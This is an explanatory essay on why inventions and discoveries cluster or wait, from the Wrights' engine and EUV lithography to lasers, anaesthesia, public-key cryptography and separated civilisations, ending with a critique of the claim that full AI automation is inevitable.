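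The Wrights got by with less power partly because they designed their propellers as rotating wings, which turned about three-quarters of the engine's power into useful thrust. With propellers that converted only half, they would have needed 18 horsepower instead of 12 to fly in the same way. They had also learnt to control an aircraft by flying gliders. How long an inventor has to wait for a light enough engine therefore depends on how good the rest of the design is.

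### What a new instrument brings into view

Scientific discoveries often wait for instruments too. Dutch spectacle makers were offering telescopes by the autumn of 1608. Thomas Harriot drew sunspots in England in December 1610, and by the following spring Johannes Fabricius in Frisia, Christoph Scheiner in Bavaria and Galileo in Italy had also seen them. The four had no shared theory of the sun, and Scheiner at first took the spots for small planets, but they all had telescopes. The news that Galileo had found moons around Jupiter with one also gave the others a good reason to observe the sky.

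A telescope was not strictly necessary to see sunspots. Chinese astronomers had recorded large ones with the naked eye for well over a thousand years. Johannes Kepler saw one in 1607 by projecting the sun's image through a small hole, but thought it was the planet Mercury. The telescope let people follow the spots from day to day, and so work out that they belonged to the sun and that the sun rotates.

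Derek de Solla Price argued late in his life that new instruments drive science more than new theories do. The physicist Freeman Dyson held a similar view. In a passage reprinted as *Tool-driven Scientific Revolutions*, he counts about twenty revolutions in five centuries that came from new tools and seven that came from new concepts. He didn't attempt a complete list, and someone who defined a revolution differently could easily get another ratio.

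Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has tried to find stronger evidence for the claim. For *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), he collected 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. He found that every Nobel-winning discovery was made with a sophisticated method or instrument.

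That result is less impressive than it sounds, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as sophisticated methods. Roger Penrose's work on black holes qualifies because it is a mathematical proof. It's hard to think of a modern discovery that would fail this test. A similar problem affects *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), in which Krauss traces over 350 fields to new tools. About a quarter of them, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, are themselves the study or use of a tool.

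In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), Krauss reports that a new tool took an average of 30 years to lead to a major discovery in the nineteenth century, 21 in the first half of the twentieth, 10 in the second half and 6 since then. If that is right, scientists now exploit new instruments quickly, as the sunspot observers did. But the average could also fall because new tools appear more often. A modern laboratory uses dozens of tools, and the newest will tend to be more recent whether or not it made the discovery possible.

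Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) finds that about one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of serendipity. These discoveries typically came soon after a new tool, and other people with the same tool could have made them. Many physicists, for example, had the kind of discharge tube Wilhelm Röntgen was using when he noticed X-rays. This is good evidence that particular discoverers were replaceable, but it doesn't show how replaceable the toolmakers were.

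Krauss's own evidence here favours the inventor. In *Discovery tools* (2026), he classes 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries as new methods or tools, and examines the ten tools that other prizewinners used most. The inventors of those ten tools were 34 on average. By his estimate, six of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money. Ernst Ruska's electron microscope of 1933 cost about $2,800, and Ernest Lawrence's first particle accelerator about $470.

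These sums look too low because they mostly cover parts, and leave out salaries and the equipment a laboratory already had. Krauss is also careless in places, and puts Jack Kilby at Bell Laboratories instead of Texas Instruments. But even if the true costs were fifty times higher, an ordinary laboratory could have afforded most of these tools. If one person can build a tool cheaply from existing parts, it was probably held back by the lack of the idea. If instruments set the pace of science, and some of the most important instruments depended on insight, then insight affected the pace too.

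Cheap tools may be harder to find now. All ten tools on Krauss's list date from 1912 to 1985. *Big and Small* (2010) plots Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy by date and size of the instrument or research group, and finds that large facilities became more important over time. The sample has only ten discoveries and the sizes are subjective, though few astronomers would disagree.

Scientists are also putting more of their effort into methods. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a program to recognise papers that mainly contribute a new method, and ran it on over 3 million articles. The share of such papers rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019, most sharply in the early 1990s, when cheap computers were spreading.

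### Why thinking harder often doesn't help

Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, treat a technology as a set of components, all of which an inventor must have. Suppose there are *N* possible components and the inventor has a random *n* of them. The chance of having all *c* components that a particular technology needs is then roughly

(*n* / *N*)ᶜ.

Satellite navigation can be described as a combination of 13 basic components, or of only three if atomic clocks, satellites and receivers are available ready-made. Skill with the other components can't make up for a missing one, so an inventor with 90 per cent of all possible components has a 25 per cent chance of having all 13 they need, but a 73 per cent chance if they need only three.

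Real inventors don't collect components at random, and Fink and Teimouri tested their model on words, recipes and combinations of drugs, which are not much like machines. But the model shows why suppliers matter so much. Watt could treat a true cylinder as a single component because Wilkinson sold him one. According to the Science Museum Group's *Drawing of Peter Ewart's design for a cylinder boring mill*, Watt kept buying cylinders from Wilkinson until 1795, almost twenty years after the first. Even if Watt's firm had fully understood how Wilkinson's mill worked, it would have needed a foundry, a waterwheel and experienced men to replace it.

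Trials also take time. An engineer who wants a turbine blade to last 1,000 hours has to run a test for about six weeks, or guess from a shorter one. If the blade breaks, the next alloy needs another test. Better theory can reduce the number of alloys worth trying, but not the time the metal takes to stretch.

Precision is also hard to achieve because machines tend to pass on their own errors. A lathe with a crooked guide cuts crooked parts, including the parts for the next lathe. In 1840 Joseph Whitworth, who had worked in Clement's shop, described one way around this for making flat metal plates. Two plates can fit together perfectly if one bulges and the other dips, but if three plates fit one another in every pairing, they must all be flat. By working on three plates in turn, with a great deal of scraping, a mechanic could produce surfaces flatter than any he had started with.

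A clever design can avoid a constraint that applies to only one way of doing the job. Newcomen's water seal made an accurately shaped cylinder unnecessary, and Britain's long-wave radar stations did without the valves that short waves required. When every known approach has the same requirement, inventors have to meet it or wait. Avoiding a constraint also usually has a drawback, as with Newcomen's engines, which burned far more coal than Watt's.

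### Thirty years to print with extreme ultraviolet

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that chip makers use to print their finest patterns, shows both possibilities at once. In modern photolithography, lenses or mirrors shrink the mask's pattern as they project it onto the chip. At the theoretical limit, the narrowest evenly spaced lines that one exposure can print have a width of

0.25 × wavelength / *NA*,

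where *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the final lens or mirror brings to the chip. Around 2004 the best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and an *NA* of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with an *NA* of only 0.33, the limit falls to about 10.

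Several groups had the idea within a few years of one another, soon after physicists had learnt to make mirrors that reflect such light. Hiroo Kinoshita's team at the Japanese telephone company NTT was first, and groups at Bell Laboratories and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California followed by 1990. If we dated the invention by its idea, it would be a typical multiple. Getting it into factories took over thirty years:

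| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1986 | Kinoshita reports the first printed images |
| 1997 | Intel and other companies start funding a joint programme at American national laboratories |
| 2001 | The programme completes a full-scale test machine |
| 2006 | The Dutch firm ASML ships two demonstration machines to research centres |
| 2010 | ASML ships its first pre-production machine |
| 2018–19 | Samsung and TSMC begin volume production |

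Most of the difficulty comes from the wavelength. Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each pair about 7 nanometres thick, and reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After eleven reflections, about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) remains. If flaws in the coatings lowered each mirror's reflectivity to 60 per cent, less than 0.4 per cent would remain.

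So the source has to be very bright. ASML's machines produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. In the early 2010s the source delivered around 10 watts, enough to print about five wafers an hour, while a factory needed about 250 watts to print 125. The tin also splashed onto the nearest mirror, and engineers had to learn by experiment how to keep the mirror clean. They reached 250 watts in 2017. One of the largest gains came from the idea of hitting each droplet with a weaker laser pulse first, which flattened it so that the main pulse turned more of the tin into glowing plasma. But they could only discover how well this worked by building sources and running them.

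ASML also relied on firms that had spent decades on their specialities, including Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. No rival had brought such a machine to market by the time production began. Kinoshita had published the principle in the 1980s, but a competitor would have needed far more than that.

Meanwhile, chip makers found ways to keep using the old light. They put water between the lens and the chip, which raised the *NA* to 1.35 and brought the limit down from 52 to 36 nanometres. They then printed patterns in several passes, with the lines of one pass falling between those of another. TSMC made its first generation of "7-nanometre" chips in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet. The extra passes made production slower and more expensive, but they gave the industry more than a decade of finer chips before the new machines were ready. They probably also delayed those machines,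 since chip makers had less reason to pay for them.

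## How long do inventions wait once they are possible?

Chip makers waited thirty years for extreme-ultraviolet printing because the engineering was hard. But an invention can also be delayed when everything it needs already exists, because nobody has thought of it or tried to make it. If prerequisites determine when inventions appear, these delays should be short. Brian Potter, who had counted cases of simultaneous invention in 2025, tried to measure the delays in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?* (2026).

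### Two dates for 166 inventions

Potter had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 estimate two dates for each of 166 inventions. The "earliest plausible" date is roughly when somebody could first have made the invention with the knowledge and materials of the time. The "straightforward" date is later, when the invention should have been so easy that several teams would come up with it.

Of the 166 inventions, 64 per cent appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, and 90 per cent within 50 years of the straightforward date. For 18 per cent, the average gap was more than a century. Recent inventions tended to appear sooner, with 75 per cent of the 60 made after 1900 coming within ten years of the straightforward date. The last prerequisite to arrive was more often technological, such as a component or a material, than scientific.

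The economist Alex Tabarrok, writing at Marginal Revolution, concludes that people usually make useful inventions quite quickly once they can. Whether that is right depends on which result one uses. If the hazard rate were the same every year and for every invention, the results would imply these waits:

| Result | Chance per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 64% within 50 years of the earliest plausible date | 2% | 49 years |
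| 90% within 50 years of the straightforward date | 4.5% | 22 years |
| 75% within 10 years of the straightforward date (after 1900) | 13% | 7 years |

An average wait of seven years is short, but an average of 49 years is longer than most inventors' careers. The chance of being invented in a given year can't have been the same for every invention. At 2 per cent a year, about 13 per cent of inventions would wait more than a century, but Potter's figure is at least 18 per cent. Many people were probably looking for some inventions and almost nobody for others.

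### Problems with the estimates

Potter published the full prompt and the model's output for every invention, so anyone can look up a date they doubt. That helps with individual mistakes, but not with biases that affect the whole list.

The most obvious source of bias is Claude's training data, which include the actual dates of these inventions and the standard histories of them. Historians tend to explain an invention by whatever came just before it. Those who write about the light bulb mention Sprengel's vacuum pump because Swan and Edison used pumps of that type, but few ask whether another pump would have worked. A model that repeats such accounts will often put the feasible date shortly before the real one. Hindsight can also make a difficult step look easy, which puts the feasible date too early. The bias toward late dates is probably stronger, because it is much easier to list what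 an inventor used than to work out what they could have done without.

Another problem with the straightforward date is that it estimates when several teams would converge on an invention, and the best evidence for that is when several teams did. So for a well-known multiple like the telephone, the estimate will almost automatically be close to the real date. If nobody was looking for an invention, there were no teams to converge, and the estimate may be too late even though the materials had been available for centuries. The 90 and 75 per cent figures therefore follow partly from how the date is defined. The 64 per cent figure avoids this problem, so it deserves more weight, and it is also the least favourable to the idea that inventions arrive soon after they become possible.

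The choice of inventions also affects the average wait. Suppose each possible invention has a 2 per cent chance of appearing each year, which makes the true average wait 50 years. Suppose also that the number of inventions becoming possible each year grows by 2 per cent annually. The average wait among inventions made in any one year would then be only about 25 years, because recently possible inventions outnumber older ones. This effect could explain some of the shorter waits after 1900.

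Still, the result for the twentieth century is believable, because cases that historians have studied closely fit it. Kilby's chip came a little over two and a half years after Bell taught other companies about diffusion, and Whittle ran his engine seven years after his patent. Radar was probably possible several years before anyone built it. The estimates for single inventions are less reliable. The one for the aeroplane, for example, relies on the doubtful claim that a light enough engine existed by about 1880. An error of ten or fifteen years matters a lot when the test is ten years, though hardly at all when it is 50.

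### When should a delay surprise us?

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, has a model of how long a wait we should expect. The clock starts only when an invention is technically possible and has a market. After that, someone still has to get the idea, be free to work on it, find money and discard the attempts that fail. Crawford names four things that affect how long this takes:

- how much research and development people are doing, in the world or in the field
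- how quickly researchers hear from one another
- how large and obvious the opportunity is
- whether society disapproves, as it once did of labour-saving machines and later of birth control

On this model, a recent invention normally waits many years, one from the eighteenth or nineteenth century several decades, and anything earlier centuries. Crawford is not surprised by the half-century between Newcomen's engine and Watt's, or by the more than ten years between Fleming's discovery of penicillin and a usable drug. A long wait for the wheeled suitcase doesn't need much explanation either, because so little depended on it. A delay is more surprising if the invention would obviously have helped a major industry.

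Potter's results fit these expectations, but the ranges are so wide that most results would. In the 2022 version of the essay, published by The Roots of Progress, Crawford said he could not immediately think of a delay that the model fails to explain. A reader objected, fairly, that the model is hard to falsify because social context can explain any delay.

All four of Crawford's factors affect how many people are searching or how well they search, and none of them is a missing component. If an invention waited sixty years because few people were free to work on it, these factors explain the wait, but prerequisites did not determine the date.

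### Delays that dissolve on inspection

An essay on standards of evidence in The Roots of Progress points out that anyone who thinks an invention could have come earlier has to check every part and process it needed. In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a small ball that steam could spin. Watt's engine produced about a quarter of a million times as much torque, by one analysis the essay cites, so Hero's ball is weak evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that the Romans could have had steam power.

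The ballpoint pen's apparent half-century delay seems to have come from problems making it work, since the idea already existed. According to ACM Ubiquity, John Loud patented one in the United States in 1888, but such pens became common only in the late 1940s and early 1950s. The ball has to carry ink to the paper while keeping air away from the ink behind it, and History of Information reports that earlier pens leaked or clogged because the ink had the wrong thickness. In Hungary, László Bíró noticed that newspaper ink dried quickly but was too thick for a fountain pen. He and his brother Georg, a chemist, developed a ball tip that could spread it. They showed the pen in 1931, and Bíró patented it in Paris in 1938.

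So most of the delay was spent on development. But newspaper ink was not new, and someone who had made the same connection in 1900 might have avoided much of the delay.

Crawford (2019) was at first very puzzled that the bicycle came so late, since it seems to need no science and no brilliant idea. But a bicycle that ordinary people would buy needed light metal frames, wire-spoked wheels, rubber tyres and a cheap, accurate chain. John Starley's successful chain-driven model appeared in 1885, and John Dunlop's inflatable tyre in 1888. Crawford later decided that materials, manufacturing and the size of the market explain the date fairly well.

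That explanation fits the bicycle of the 1880s better than its ancestor. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, built a two-wheeled wooden machine with iron tyres, which the rider pushed along with his feet. It could reach about 12 miles an hour. For centuries, inventors had tried to build four-wheeled human-powered carriages, as Drais himself had at first, but these were too heavy. His two-wheeled machine reportedly had brass ball bearings, which were fairly new, but carriages had always run without them, and a slightly slower machine would still have been worth riding. The missing step seems to have been the idea of modelling the machine on a horse instead of a carriage.

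Pedals then took until about the 1860s to appear, although some people claim they date from 1839. IEEE Spectrum calls this delay puzzling because the same decades produced locomotives and steamships. Part of the bicycle's delay therefore remains unexplained.

### Delays that look like missing insight

Blast furnaces made better iron in winter because winter air is drier, but ironmasters in the early nineteenth century thought the cold was responsible and tried to keep the air cool. James Beaumont Neilson, who managed the Glasgow gasworks, was trying to solve a problem at one ironworks when he found that heating the air improved the furnace. He patented the method in 1828. At the Clyde ironworks, the coal needed for a ton of iron fell from about eight tons to about five within a year, and most British ironmasters had adopted hot blast by 1835.

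The first version heated the air only to about 150°C, which could be done with an iron vessel over a fire, and furnace owners had long had both. They also had a motive, since fuel was one of their main costs. This is a very clear case of a false belief holding back an invention, much like that of Bell's engineers, who kept removing the oxide layer from their transistors.

John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733 is nearly as good an example of a long wait. It let a weaver send the thread across the loom by jerking a cord. As Crawford notes, quoting the historian Anton Howes, Kay added only some wood and string to a tool that people had used for thousands of years, and cloth was England's main industry. Disapproval may explain some of the delay, because angry weavers eventually drove Kay out of the country, but it is unlikely to have stopped everyone from trying the idea at home.

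The cotton gin is weaker evidence, because Eli Whitney built his in 1793, only a few years after spinning machines had greatly raised the demand for cotton. Crawford once put it in the same class because it is little more than a box, a wire mesh and a toothed drum.

The safety pin, which Walter Hunt patented in New York in 1849, is even simpler. By the usual account, he twisted the first one out of wire in a few hours to pay off a $15 debt. But Bronze Age Europeans already fastened their clothes with fibulae, brooches that also used a spring and a catch. If a fibula counts as a safety pin, the invention was about three thousand years old. If not, Hunt contributed a cheap, plain version with a cover for the point, which may have needed cheap wire. By then, people also used buttons for much of what fibulae had done. Nothing obvious prevented a medieval smith from making a pin like Hunt's, but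 few people would have wanted one.

Science has similar cases. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, proposed the word "postmature" for discoveries that seem to have come late. A discovery qualifies only if scientists at an earlier time had the methods to make it, could have understood it, and could have seen why it mattered.

Their example is the discovery that bacteria can exchange genes, which Joshua Lederberg himself made with Edward Tatum in 1946. They argue that the experiment was feasible by 1908, when Carl Browning used drug resistance to tell strains of microbes apart. But biologists had called bacteria "fission fungi" since 1875 and assumed that they reproduced only by dividing. Anyone who saw bacteria vary suspected contamination. Lederberg was a medical student with no scientific career to lose, so he could risk an experiment that was likely to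 fail. He arrived at Tatum's laboratory in March and had his result early in May.

Lederberg was not a neutral judge of whether his own discovery was overdue, and the paper concedes that any such judgement is conjecture. It also gives a reason to doubt that the discovery was overdue. With the methods of 1946, only about one in twenty strains of the bacterium *E. coli* shows the effect. A scientist who had tried ten strains at random in 1908 would have had a 40 per cent chance of finding it. One who had tried a single strain would almost certainly have missed it and taken the result as support for the mistaken belief that bacteria don't have sex.

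### The maser and the laser

The maser, which amplifies microwaves, is a well-known example of a late invention. Its principle goes back to Albert Einstein's work of 1916 and 1917. Einstein showed that a passing wave can make a molecule in a high-energy state give up its energy as more of the same wave. A molecule in the low-energy state does the opposite and absorbs the wave. At temperature *T*, the number in the high state divided by the number in the low state is

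e^(−*E*/*kT*),

where *E* is the difference in energy and *k* is a constant. This is always less than 1, so waves normally get weaker as they pass through matter. To amplify them, one needs more molecules in the high state than in the low one.

Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, saw how to do this in 1951. For ammonia at a wavelength of 1.25 centimetres, the ratio of high-energy to low-energy molecules is already about 0.996 at room temperature, so only some of the low-energy molecules need to be removed. An electric field steered these away and sent the high-energy molecules into a metal cavity, where the wave built up. Townes's group had the device working by 1953 according to the American Physical Society, or by 1954 according to the American Institute of Physics.

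The maser also needed microwave cavities, waveguides and detectors, which engineers had developed for wartime radar. Counted from the end of the war, the wait for Townes's idea was about six years rather than 35. The equipment existed in those years, but few people understood both molecules and microwave technology. Townes had studied molecules in the 1930s and worked on radar during the war, and then the US navy pressed him to find a source of shorter waves.

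The laser, which does the same with light, is the better example of missing insight. Whinnery, in *Interactions Between the Science and Technology of Lasers*, thinks that the technology of the 1930s was good enough for some kinds of laser, including the helium–neon laser, which is basically a glass tube of gas with an electric current through it and a mirror at each end. Spectroscopists of the time understood that matter could in principle amplify light. But good enough mirrors might have been difficult to make in 1935, because the first gas laser amplified light by only a per cent or two on each pass and its mirrors had to lose less than that.

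Many lasers are simpler than most masers, but even after the maser was invented, people took several years to try the same principle with light. Whinnery thinks part of the reason was psychological. In radio, every move to shorter waves had been harder than the last, so most people assumed that light would be harder still.

Once somebody had explained how to build a laser, progress was very fast. Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, dates the idea to late 1957 and counts five working versions by the end of 1960. Townes and his colleague Arthur Schawlow published their design in 1958. In 1962, four groups announced semiconductor lasers. For the simplest lasers, the most important new thing was the design, although a burst of invention like this, seen alone, might suggest a new material or instrument.

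### What lists of multiples can't show

The maser was another simultaneous invention. While Townes was trying to build one, Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov were working on the same idea in the Soviet Union, and Joseph Weber had proposed it independently in the United States by 1952. Townes later recalled, in an account published by Nokia, that he knew of nobody else who was trying to build one.

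Hot blast was probably a multiple as well. Thomas Botfield, a Shropshire ironmaster, patented a way of using heated air in furnaces in 1828, the same year as Neilson. Hot blast had by then been possible for decades at least, so, as with the jet engine, the short gap between the inventors does not show how long the invention had waited.

General anaesthesia is an even more striking case. Marginal Revolution picks it out from Potter's results, along with the stethoscope and reinforced concrete, as very far behind its time. Chemists had known how to make ether since the sixteenth century, and Humphry Davy suggested in 1800 that surgeons might use nitrous oxide. There was clearly demand. Yet Crawford Long first operated with ether in Georgia in 1842, Horace Wells had a tooth out under nitrous oxide in 1844, and William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. Wells and Morton had once been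 partners, but Long worked independently of both. Surgeons could have used ether for centuries, but these three events all fell within four years.

The inventions clustered partly because inhaling ether or laughing gas had recently become a popular amusement. Both Long and Wells noticed that people who hurt themselves while intoxicated felt no pain. Shared conditions like this can explain why the inventors came close together, but not why nobody had invented anesthesia a hundred years earlier.

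Other overlooked ideas never get onto the lists, either because only one person eventually has them or because they are methods, and the compilers mostly looked for discoveries and devices. On Marginal Revolution in 2010, Tabarrok gave randomised clinical trials and experimental economics as examples of overlooked ideas. Adam Smith could have run an economics experiment with a few volunteers and some coins, but such experiments took off only in the 1960s.

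An invention that everyone is still overlooking has no inventor and no date, so it can't appear on a list of multiples or among Potter's 166.

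## Do isolated groups make the same inventions, and does that make technology inevitable?

Comparing a group of inventors with another group that couldn't copy from it can show what the first group overlooked. Wars, state secrecy and oceans have kept people apart for years or even millennia. If prerequisites determine what comes next, separated groups that start with the same knowledge should keep making much the same inventions at about the same time.

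### Science divided by the First World War

World War I cut scientists in Germany and Austria-Hungary off from those in Britain, France and, later, the United States. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the break partly from the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on new journals. A German chemistry journal that used to arrive 26 days after publication took about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. The Allied countries then boycotted German and Austrian scientists until 1926.

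After 1914, citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent relative to citations of research from the author's own country. The fall in enemy citations alone was smaller, because a citation that moves from a foreign paper to a domestic one changes the difference between foreign and domestic citations by two. The yearly estimates imply that the enemy side's share of citations fell from about 26 per cent before the war to about 7 per cent at the end of it. Authors kept citing the enemy's prewar papers, so they had probably not seen the new ones.

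The two sides' research topics also drifted apart. Iaria and colleagues used a program that measures how similar two titles are in meaning, and compared each paper with the closest recent one from the other side. The similarity fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to papers from home. Leaving out the chemists, who did the most weapons research, hardly changed the result.

This is surprising on a strict view of prerequisites, because both sides began with the same journals and much the same instruments. It suggests that much of the similarity in ordinary science comes from scientists reading one another's work. But a paper's title shows its topic, not its findings. Two camps could also drift apart in most of their work and still make the same few important discoveries.

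The war also slowed some fields more than others. American biochemists had relied heavily on German research, and after 1914 their output fell by about 30 per cent compared with that of American biologists, who had relied on it less. This fits the view that knowledge is a prerequisite for new work. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, which fits the view that ability matters too, although the more productive half had also been publishing more to begin with.

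### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War separation lasted much longer. Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad, and mathematicians needed permission to publish outside the country. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared the fields Soviet and American mathematicians worked in between 1984 and 1989. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians published about 140 papers on integral equations for every 100 American ones. In statistics, they published only about 6 for every 100 American papers.

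Some of the reasons had little to do with mathematics. Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability in Moscow that attracted gifted students for four decades, and the United States had no equivalent. Soviet mathematicians had less money for computers, and some reportedly avoided statistics because handling sensitive data was politically dangerous.

When the barrier came down around 1990, researchers found results they had been missing. Persi Diaconis at Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet visitor said that his own colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, and citations to old Soviet papers rose too.

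Borjas and Doran write that Soviet mathematicians "never replicated" a large body of American work on shapes called manifolds. Their evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests, because they count papers by field rather than by theorem, and a field with few papers might still contain the main results. The isolation was also incomplete, because American organisations had been translating Soviet journals since 1949.

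Translation didn't always prevent repeated discoveries. In January 1962 NASA announced that its satellite Explorer XII had discovered a new radiation belt around the earth. Soviet rockets had found the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961, but the Americans concerned had evidently not read them. This was a genuine multiple, and it happened because both countries had recently learnt to send instruments into space.

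Both separations broadly fit Clancy's view that important ideas are much more likely than minor ones to have a second discoverer. In the early 1970s, for example, the computer scientists Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently found that a huge range of hard problems are equivalent, so that a fast method for one would solve them all. One famous example can't establish a general pattern, and Clancy suggests a better test: counting how many of the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never reached the West had a Western counterpart.

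### A cipher that two groups invented

Secrecy can isolate groups more completely than war, because neither group knows the other exists. This happened with radar and with public-key cryptography, which protects most internet traffic and is the better documented case.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, when the armed forces were having trouble managing so many keys. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone thought a shared secret was obviously necessary, so nobody looked for a way to avoid it.

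Ellis got the idea from an October 1944 report by the Bell telephone company. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line, which only that person could then subtract. Ellis saw that a coded message might need no shared secret if the recipient took part in the coding. In bed one night, he proved in a few minutes that this was possible in principle.

Ellis didn't have a practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver picks two large prime numbers and sends out only their product, *N*. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power *N*, and sends the remainder after dividing by *N*. With the primes 5 and 7, *N* is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. Someone who knows the primes can work out that raising 18 to the 11th power and taking the remainder again gives back 2. An eavesdropper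 would first have to split *N* into its primes, which is easy for 35 but extremely hard for a number with hundreds of digits.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later published nearly the same method, now called RSA. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford had already published the general idea. According to *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, they knew nothing of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997.

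| Step | At GCHQ | In the open | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of coding without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, by June 1976 | About 6 years |
| A method based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Agreeing a secret key in public | Malcolm Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months on paper |
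| A method based on the "knapsack" problem | Never | Ralph Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | No second inventor |

The three-month gap is misleading because, according to Ellis, Williamson had the idea for agreeing a key much earlier than he wrote it up. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes a clumsier scheme, in which the message crosses the line three times, although many accounts date the key agreement idea to that year. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), Williamson explained part of the delay by saying he had "come to doubt the whole theory". He could not prove that the method was secure.

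GCHQ also found the method based on primes before the one for agreeing on a key, while public researchers found them in the reverse order. Neither method depends on the other. GCHQ lost little by missing the knapsack method, because it turned out to be weak.

Shared conditions explain part of the clustering. The number theory that Cocks used goes back to the eighteenth century, but using the method on large numbers required a computer. By 1970, armies and businesses were also sending far more messages that needed protection. Still, a false belief had kept people from looking for such a method, and the open invention came six years after Ellis's proof. Because GCHQ kept its work secret, its earlier success did not make the method available to the public any sooner.

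Secret wartime research on nuclear reactors shows how much the form of a discovery can vary. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* describes physicist Spencer Weart's study of six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. The teams had the same starting point, because physicists had published the discovery of nuclear fission in 1939. All six found the four-factor formula, which multiplies four quantities to estimate how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, and so whether a chain reaction can keep going. But they wrote the formula differently and emphasised different parts of it, and only two made it part of their experimental work.

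### The Old World and the New

The longest separation began more than 10,000 years ago, when rising seas covered the land bridge between Asia and Alaska. People on both sides later developed farming, cities, writing, bronze and monumental buildings. The archaeologist John Rowe listed 60 parallels between the ancient Mediterranean and the Andes, including reed boats, plumb bobs and counting boards. Hunters in South America and Southeast Asia independently invented blowguns that shot similar poisoned darts.

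Kelly also used John Troeng's catalogue of 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions (Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia). People in the Americas also made 22 of them. Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

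These correlations are less impressive than they look. The catalogue leaves out any innovation that one of the three Old World regions didn't make. Some of the order is unavoidable, since nobody can weave cloth without thread. The innovations are also spread over such long periods that two regions could differ by thousands of years and still have nearly the same order. Kelly says that metalwork always follows pottery, but people around the Great Lakes, where lumps of nearly pure copper lay close to the surface, hammered copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots.

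The differences between isolated groups are just as striking. Nobody in the Americas smelted iron or used an animal-drawn plough before Europeans arrived. Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines, but they had no carts or potter's wheels. Yet they were making rubber balls by about 1600 BC, some three thousand years before Europeans saw rubber.

Geography explains some of this well. Rubber trees grew in Mesoamerica but not in Europe, and Mesoamericans had no oxen or horses to pull a cart or a plough. But geography doesn't explain why they had no potter's wheels or handcarts, neither of which needs an animal. Europeans also went without a useful version of the wheel for a long time. They had carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages.

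Isolated groups made the same inventions at very different times. Mesopotamians were writing by about 3200 BC, some two thousand years or more before the earliest known writing in the Americas. Differences in crops, animals and population size may explain most of that delay. But with only two large, well-separated cases, nobody can say how much was due to geography and how much to chance.

### "Discovered, not forged"

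In October 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, used this kind of history to make a prediction about artificial intelligence. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that the tree of technologies is "discovered, not forged", meaning that each technology depends on earlier ones in a way nobody chose. It predicts that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people decide now.

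Their evidence is that independent inventors often reach the same invention, as with aluminium, the jet engine and the telephone, and that isolated civilisations develop similar technologies and institutions. They compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who arrived in 1519. Both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and the number zero.

From there they argue that AI that can fully replace human workers is inevitable. A tool that helps a cleaner still needs a cleaner in every room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms by themselves. They expect countries and companies that refuse such machines to fall behind, so they think people can only hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to build it.

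Some of the examples are weaker than they seem. Zero reached Europe from India through Arab mathematicians, so the Spanish didn't develop it independently. Aluminium and the jet engine are good examples of two people succeeding independently at about the same time, but both inventions had probably been possible for years.

### Did GPT-4 arrive on schedule?

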